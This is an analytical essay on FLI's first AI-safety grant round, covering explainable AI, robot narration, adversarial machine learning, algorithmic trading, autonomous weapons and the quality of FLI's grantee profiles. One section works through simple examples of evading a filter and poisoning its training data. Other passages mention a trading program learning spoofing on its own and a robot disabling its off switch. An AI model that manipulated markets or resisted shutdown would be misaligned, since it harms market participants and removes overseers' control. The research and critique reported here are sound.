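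The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because asthma patients received prompt, aggressive treatment for lung problems. It was very accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had such treatment. Because the asthma term was visible, a doctor could spot the mistake and set the term to zero.

This works much less well for images or text, where a model may combine millions of features. A complete account of a large neural network's decision would be too complex to understand, and any simpler account leaves out part of the real cause. Weld and Bansal describe a bird-recognition system, apparently the one in Davey's toucan example, whose explanations sometimes mention details that aren't in the picture. They also cite research showing that people find a claim more believable just because it comes with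 an explanation.

A system's explanation of its own decision should therefore be tested. Davey ends the article with Weld's hope that conversation will build trust, but a fluent, inaccurate explanation could build trust too. In their paper, Weld and Bansal imagine a user who suspects that a fish classifier is relying on the background. The user removes the background and runs the classifier again, which checks the explanation against the system's behaviour.

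### Weld's article and his grant

FLI's grant for Weld's proposal to give AI systems social norms was titled "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning", which sounds like different research. According to the summary on Kumar's page, planning software couldn't tell harmful side effects from good ones, and Weld wanted to fix this. Davey's article doesn't mention side effects or the grant's title. Its closest link to the grant is the rule about novel plans, since a system that asked for approval would gradually learn norms.

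The grant paid for some of the research on explanations. Weld and Bansal acknowledge it in their 2018 paper, along with funding from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Weld's professorship. They argue that an explanation can reveal that a system has the wrong objective, and warn that a formally correct plan can still be disastrous if it rests on false assumptions.

So the grant's scope had widened by 2018, and Weld and Davey chose to present the research on explanations to the public. The team had not necessarily abandoned the work on ethics. The only publication on Kumar's page is a commentary for the news site GeekWire from May 2016, but FLI may never have updated the list. The acknowledgement also doesn't show whether Weld would have studied explanations without FLI's money, a question related to Open Philanthropy's concern about relabelled research.

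### A robot that describes its journey

Veloso's grant, by contrast, was for work on explanations from the start. Her CoBots are wheeled robots that carry objects and guide visitors around buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Marquart (2016), in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, they had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, often out of sight, and people wondered what they had been doing. The robots' records consisted of numbers, such as distances to walls and map coordinates, so Veloso's team wrote software to turn them into English.

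Marquart explains that a developer might want a long account that includes battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long a trip takes. The paper behind the article, by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization*, defines three settings that control the account:

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; turns and straight stretches; landmarks |
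| Part of the route | Everything; one building or floor; the area around one place |
| Detail | One overall statement; one statement per floor; every stretch |

The software labels the points on a route, selects the part that the listener wants and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment. For one trip between two offices, the most detailed account with landmarks had seven parts and mentioned a lift, a bridge and a kitchen. A short account of the same trip was "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

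The team tested all 36 combinations of settings on 24 randomly generated routes, which produced 864 accounts. The detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the other settings, and the overall statements averaged 10 to 18. The settings changed the length as intended, but the team didn't test whether listeners found the accounts useful. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, lists a second paper, in which the team studied how people ask for different accounts. They used the results to teach the robot to interpret requests, such as requests for more detail.

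Marquart writes that the researchers were working on explaining why the robots took a particular route, but the software in the paper could only describe the route. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a master's thesis that Veloso co-supervised, distinguishes description from explanation. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and it becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path.

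Selvaraj also found that labelling maps by hand would take too long in large or new buildings. He trained a neural network to recognise which floor a CoBot was on from its camera image, and it made no mistakes on a new set of test images. He then used software to explain the network's answer by naming objects in the parts of the image that had most influenced it. This explained how the robot identified its location, but still not why it had chosen its route.

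Later researchers replaced the handwritten templates with a large language model. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* describes RONAR, a system that narrates a robot's experiences and helps people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently. A language model can describe events that nobody wrote a template for, but it is much more likely to invent details, such as a kitchen that wasn't there, because a template takes its details only from the robot's map and route.

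### Attacks on learning systems

Rubinstein, at the University of Melbourne, studied mistakes that someone causes on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, which probably dates from late 2016, compares his project to walking around an existing castle to look for holes in the walls, rather than building a new one. His team had altered a picture of one person's face so that a recognition program took it for someone else, although the two faces didn't look alike to a human. He wanted to build a tool that companies and government agencies could use to find such weaknesses in their own systems.

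The article doesn't explain how the tool would find them. A filter might, for example, measure two features of a file, a and b, and block the file if 3a + b − 4 is above zero. A malicious file with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 3, so the filter blocks it. The attacker wants to change the file as little as possible, so he reduces a three times as much as b, which lowers the score fastest. Cutting a by 0.9 and b by 0.3 brings the score to zero, and the file gets through.

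Real systems are rarely this simple, so the attacker uses gradient descent, which means taking a small step, working out the best direction again and repeating. The abstract in Kumar's *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (2016) proposes software that calculates the direction automatically from a learning system's code. Security staff would then no longer have to redo the mathematics for every new system, a requirement that was one of Rubinstein's main complaints about existing tools.

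The abstract also covers poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, but the article doesn't mention it. Suppose a filter gives each file a danger score and blocks any file above a limit, set halfway between the average scores of the harmless and malicious files in its training data. If those averages are 2 and 8, the limit is 5, and the filter blocks a file that scores 5.5. If the training data has ten harmless files and an attacker adds five that score 8 but are labeled "harmless", the harmless average rises to 4 and the limit to 6. The filter then allows the file that scores 5.5, even though the attacker hasn't changed it.

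*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Rubinstein, 2017) examines when gradient descent fails as a way to attack support vector machines, which classify a new input by comparing it with stored examples. A common measure of similarity is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two inputs and γ controls how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of 1, the slope of this curve is about 0.74 when γ is 1 but only 0.0009 when γ is 10, which leaves an attacker almost no slope to follow. The paper reports that the attacks' success rate changes sharply as γ varies, and that a careful choice of γ helps the classifier resist them without making it less accurate.

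That defence works against one method of attack, but the same paper introduces another attack. A testing tool that relied on gradient descent alone might therefore report that a system was secure when the tool had only got stuck. Rubinstein told FLI that an attacker "only needs to succeed at one point", while the defender has to succeed everywhere.

### Markets

Wellman, at the University of Michigan, studied automated trading, where one firm's error or trick can hurt people with no connection to it. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) includes in full Davey's article on him, which begins with the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012, Knight's new software mistakenly activated a testing program and sent millions of bad orders. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly four times its profit for the previous year.

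Knight's story shows how fast an ordinary software fault can make automated trading go wrong. Wellman was more worried that a trading program might learn to manipulate a market without anyone telling it to. One form of manipulation is spoofing, in which a trader places a bid they intend to cancel and profits when the false signal moves the price. His team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn how to detect it and design markets that are less vulnerable.

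Davey asks what would happen if one line of code could affect the whole financial system, but doesn't describe the part of the project that addressed this. Wellman planned to model the network of debts between institutions and study how a sudden price movement could turn into a wider panic. Wellman (2025) is still concerned about manipulation, and warns in *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* that new AI could make it worse and open loopholes in regulation.

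### Law and war

The Future of Life Institute gave "special attention to autonomous weapons" in November 2016, with articles on Asaro and Roff, according to its *FLI November, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Counting these two, 18 grantees are known to have an article.

Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, imagines a military robot that can't tell civilians from soldiers and kills dozens before its commanders can stop it. A war crimes prosecution has to prove intention, but the robot has no intentions in the legal sense and the commanders never meant it to kill civilians. Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, contrasts this with self-driving cars. A carmaker can accept strict liability, which means paying for accidental harm whether or not it was at fault, and this gives it a reason to build safer cars. The victims of an autonomous weapon have no comparable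 claim.

Asaro argues that commanders should have to show that they can control a system before they use it. He observes that they feel less responsible as weapons become less predictable. He would prohibit automating decisions to use lethal force. Kumar (2016) writes in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* that Asaro's grant covered autonomous systems of every kind, including software that roams the internet. Davey covers this wider subject mainly in the comparison with cars.

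Roff, who worked at Arizona State University and Oxford, started with weapons that already existed. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) describes her database of 284 systems from Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She recorded which of about 20 abilities each system had, such as navigation and target identification, and combined these into three indices. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and on finding targets, but few, if any, could set goals or make plans.

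She also objected to the military's assurance that a human will always be "in the loop". The assurance is true of almost any weapon, since nobody expects a plane to leave its hangar and go to war by itself. She and Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 proposed more specific tests of "meaningful human control". For example, the technology should be predictable, and people should have accurate information and enough time to intervene.

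Davey says that his confused robot scenario may never occur. Roff's data makes it look less remote, because a robot that moves by itself and misidentifies its targets could kill the wrong people even without goals of its own. Many weapons already had the abilities involved.

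## How reliable was the series, and whom did it reach?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its news site to provide "detailed and nuanced reporting", according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The articles on FLI's grantees are a good source for what the researchers wanted to do and why, but a poor one for how well it worked, because the writers relied almost entirely on the researchers themselves.

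### The usual article

Two more articles bring the number of grantees profiled to 20. Davey (2016) interviewed Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA for *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, and Marquart (2018) interviewed Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, for *Transparent and Interpretable AI*. The table compares how these two articles and seven others begin and end.

| Grantee | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
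| Conitzer | A child on a bicycle swerves in front of a car | A welcome to the age of moral robots |
| Parkes | A self-driving car turns across traffic | Parkes asks where the hard problems will be |
| Steunebrink | Machines that can redesign themselves | The work is daunting, but failure would be worse |
| Christiano | Siri's mistakes | Success would be a big step towards trustworthy AI |
| Russell | A Roomba and a kitten's mess | A robot asks King Midas to think again |
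| Rubinstein | A nation's cyber defences | Better tools will help the defenders |
| Weld | A Go program that can't explain its moves | Conversation will build trust |
| Liang | A bill on self-driving cars | A new generation of reliable systems |
| Platzer | A health app, bank transfers and GPS | A complicated world needs complicated safety analysis |

Most of the writers started with a familiar device or story, explained a problem, described the researcher's method and ended hopefully. The endings vary more than the openings, and the profiles of Steunebrink, Parkes and Platzer end fairly soberly.

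None of the nine articles quotes an independent expert or a critic. Conn's article on Russell comes closest, mentioning a piece in MIT Technology Review which claimed that real AI scientists weren't worried about an existential threat. She quotes at length from a rebuttal Russell co-wrote but doesn't give the argument he was answering.

This hides disagreements, even among the grantees. Steunebrink doubted proofs of safety because designers can't foresee every environment. He told Davey that he would rather start with a small "seed" of code and teach a machine like a child, testing what it has understood before each new lesson. Platzer relies on the kind of proof that Steunebrink distrusts, and neither article mentions the other man's view. Platzer did have a partial answer to Steunebrink's objection. He planned to give a car several models of what the driver ahead might be doing, such as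 looking for a parking space or changing lanes, and have it switch to whichever fitted best, though the right model might not be among them.

Creighton's article on Platzer is the only one of the nine with a numerical result. Platzer's team builds theorem provers, programs that help people construct and check mathematical proofs, and uses them to prove that the controller of a car or aircraft is safe. In the team's earlier prover, the correctness of a proof depended on all 66,000 lines of code. In the new one, KeYmaera X, it depends on only 2,000, although the whole program is as large as before. At one mistake per 1,000 lines, the critical code would contain about 2 mistakes instead of 66. This makes the proofs more trustworthy, but they still apply only to a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings. The article also mentions a 90% reduction in crashes, but this is a hope about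 future systems, and Creighton gives no source for it.

Some articles outside this group do give results, such as Ziebart's 16% improvement on ImageNet. In other cases the results existed, but the writer left them out. Liang thought a system should say "I don't know" rather than guess how many painkillers someone should take, and Marquart presents this as a problem Liang's team was working on. The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2016 had already listed a paper by the team with one solution, in which a system answers only if all the models that fit its training data give the same answer. If nine such models give an answer of two tablets and a tenth gives four, the system declines to answer. Readers would have learned a lot from one sentence on how often the system declined.

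No failed attempt appears in any of the nine. Researchers certainly had some to report, as Dietterich's "terrible" early results show.

### A funder writing about its own grantees

FLI chose the researchers, paid them and employed most of the writers, so it had an interest in making the grants look well spent. The researchers also had an interest in pleasing FLI. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI issued most of its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, so some grantees were probably still waiting for their next payment when they gave interviews.

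FLI usually disclosed the connection. At least seven of the nine articles end with the line about the grants and their donors, though Creighton's article on Platzer doesn't. The line reads more like a thank-you than a warning, since it calls the donations "generous" and doesn't mention that FLI selected the project. In the article on Liang, the line continues with an invitation to apply for the 2018 grants, so the article also advertised the program. FLI added a note to a podcast with Asaro and Roff saying that its interviews don't necessarily represent its views. The note distances FLI from its guests' opinions but doesn't address its funding of their research.

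The long quotations count in the series' favour because they include statements that didn't suit the funder. Conitzer told Futurism that rogue AI wiping out humanity wasn't a viable threat and wouldn't be for a long time, and FLI, which exists to prevent large-scale risks, republished the interview. Rubinstein admitted that attackers would keep their natural advantage over the people using his tool.

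Quoting researchers does not prevent exaggeration, however. Platzer calls KeYmaera X a "gigantic, quantum leap" and says it is far more rigorous than anyone else's work, and no rival comments on this. The writers can also exaggerate when they paraphrase, as Conn did in her unqualified claim about the off switch.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published its own review of the grants. The review was not independent, because Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the round and FLI staff reviewed the page before publication. Many of the judgements also came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round and had since joined Open Philanthropy. Even so, the review is much more critical than FLI's articles.

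| Number of projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without this round |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it probably wouldn't have funded, some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Projects by people or groups in the effective altruism community, who might well have done similar work anyway |
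| 2 | The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, both likely to be valuable |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. These groups add up to 29 projects, so at least eight of the 37 got no stated judgement. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in several of these ratings because it hadn't evaluated the projects in depth.

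Open Philanthropy also looked at the projects that its money had probably made possible. About eight had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable record for projects that FLI might otherwise have rejected, but first-year reports are weak evidence, especially if the grantees wrote them. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that all eight had depended on its money, since FLI might have funded some of them by shrinking other grants.

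In the review's most serious criticism, Open Philanthropy said it had become "somewhat more concerned" that researchers might propose work that was nominally about safety but which they would have done anyway. It gave no examples, and such cases are hard to identify from outside. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's list of papers for 2016 includes four from Ermon's team on better ways to calculate or sample probabilities. According to FLI's notes, such methods could make AI systems easier to verify. That is plausible, but a researcher with no interest in safety could have written the same papers. Weld's shift from ethics to explanations raises a similar question.

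The small size of the grants makes the worry more credible. Many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. A grant that small is more likely to supplement a professor's existing research than to start a new line of research.

Readers can't combine this review with the articles to find out which projects did well. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect people's reputations, and FLI's writers named the projects but didn't rate them. Readers can't tell, for example, whether Veloso's robot project was one of the four best or one of the two disappointing ones.

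### Did FLI's outreach improve press coverage?

Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles about AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and more sympathetic to people who were worried. It didn't know how large the change was or how much the grant round had contributed, and it didn't mention the profiles when discussing this change.

Open Philanthropy had earlier expressed doubts about FLI's outreach. In 2016 it recommended $100,000 for FLI's general costs, when FLI needed about $150,000 a year for a two-person communications staff. Open Philanthropy thought that media discussion of AI risk was often poorly informed and that a good news operation could help, but FLI's public content so far did not seem to it "highly likely to contribute to improved press coverage". It added that this impression could be wrong and that the work was at an early stage. The grant was for FLI's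 2016 plans, so the criticism probably concerns content published before nearly all the profiles.

A few other websites reposted material from the series. In August 2016 the futurist Gerd Leonhard posted an extract from the Futurism article on Conitzer and called it a "good read". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduced part of Davey's article on Asaro. Conn's interview with Asaro and Roff also ran on HuffPost as *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, but on a platform where contributors posted freely, so a HuffPost editor may not have chosen it. These reposts gave the articles extra readers, but they aren't assessments of the articles' quality.

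### Readers, papers and workshops

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported roughly half a million visits to its website's articles and pages in 2016. Much of that traffic went to a general introduction to the benefits and risks of AI, which had hundreds of thousands of hits. In 2017, nearly a million people visited the site and over half a million read the introduction, according to FLI's *2017 Annual Report*.

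FLI didn't publish readership figures for the profile articles, but its list of the five most-read articles of 2017 gives an upper limit on their readership. The top article, about how many of history's scientists are alive today, had just over 47,000 readers. No profile article made the list, so each had fewer readers than that, or at most about one visitor in twenty. The top article dated from 2015 and another on the list from August 2016, so age doesn't explain the profiles' absence. An article by Conn on how to align AI with human values, also the subject of her article on Russell, came fifth, so readers had some interest in the topic.

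FLI reached far more people with video. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute drama about cheap autonomous weapons, had around 60 million views across platforms. FLI's spending on outreach and education rose from about $180,000 in 2016 (7% of $2.6 million) to about $520,000 in 2017 (26% of $2 million), mainly for the website and educational videos.

The annual reports also include figures for the grantees' academic output. The grants had paid for only 15 of the 87 workshops in the 2016 report, so most were events that grantees simply attended. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute added 33 papers to the earlier 43 and counted another 118 conferences and workshops. The research programme was clearly active, but papers for specialists don't by themselves improve public understanding.

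Visitor numbers don't measure understanding, because someone can open an article and leave after the first paragraph. To find out whether readers learned anything, FLI could have asked them why a robot might disable its off switch, both before and after they read the article, and compared the answers.

### The 2018 grants and FLI's later message

The second grant round, which FLI opened in December 2017 and announced in July 2018, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks. FLI explained that research on near-term safety was by then "more firmly established". Its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna told Conn that the first round had covered a diverse set of topics, while the new one was "more narrowly focused".

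Two researchers from the first round won grants again, and their projects illustrate the change. Ermon's 2015 grant was for calculating probabilities reliably, while his new one gave him $100,000 to study value alignment among several agents. Evans received $225,000 to study "factored cognition", breaking a hard question into steps that people can handle. Davey's article on him came out less than three months later, which may be why it covers Christiano's amplification as well as human biases.

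About a quarter of the round's $2 million went to two non-technical projects, on governance and on incentives for safety in a race to build AI. But none of the ten titles mentions weapons, financial markets or hacking, which were all subjects of articles about the first round.

The articles calmly explained unfinished research, whereas FLI's recent output includes a video titled *AI turns $1 into $1,000,000, but ends a life* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In a banner above *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview about technical safety problems, FLI now asks visitors to sign a statement against "unsafe superintelligence". Below Conn's article on Russell, FLI links to a February 2026 statement in which Tegmark calls on lawmakers to write "red lines" for AI into law.
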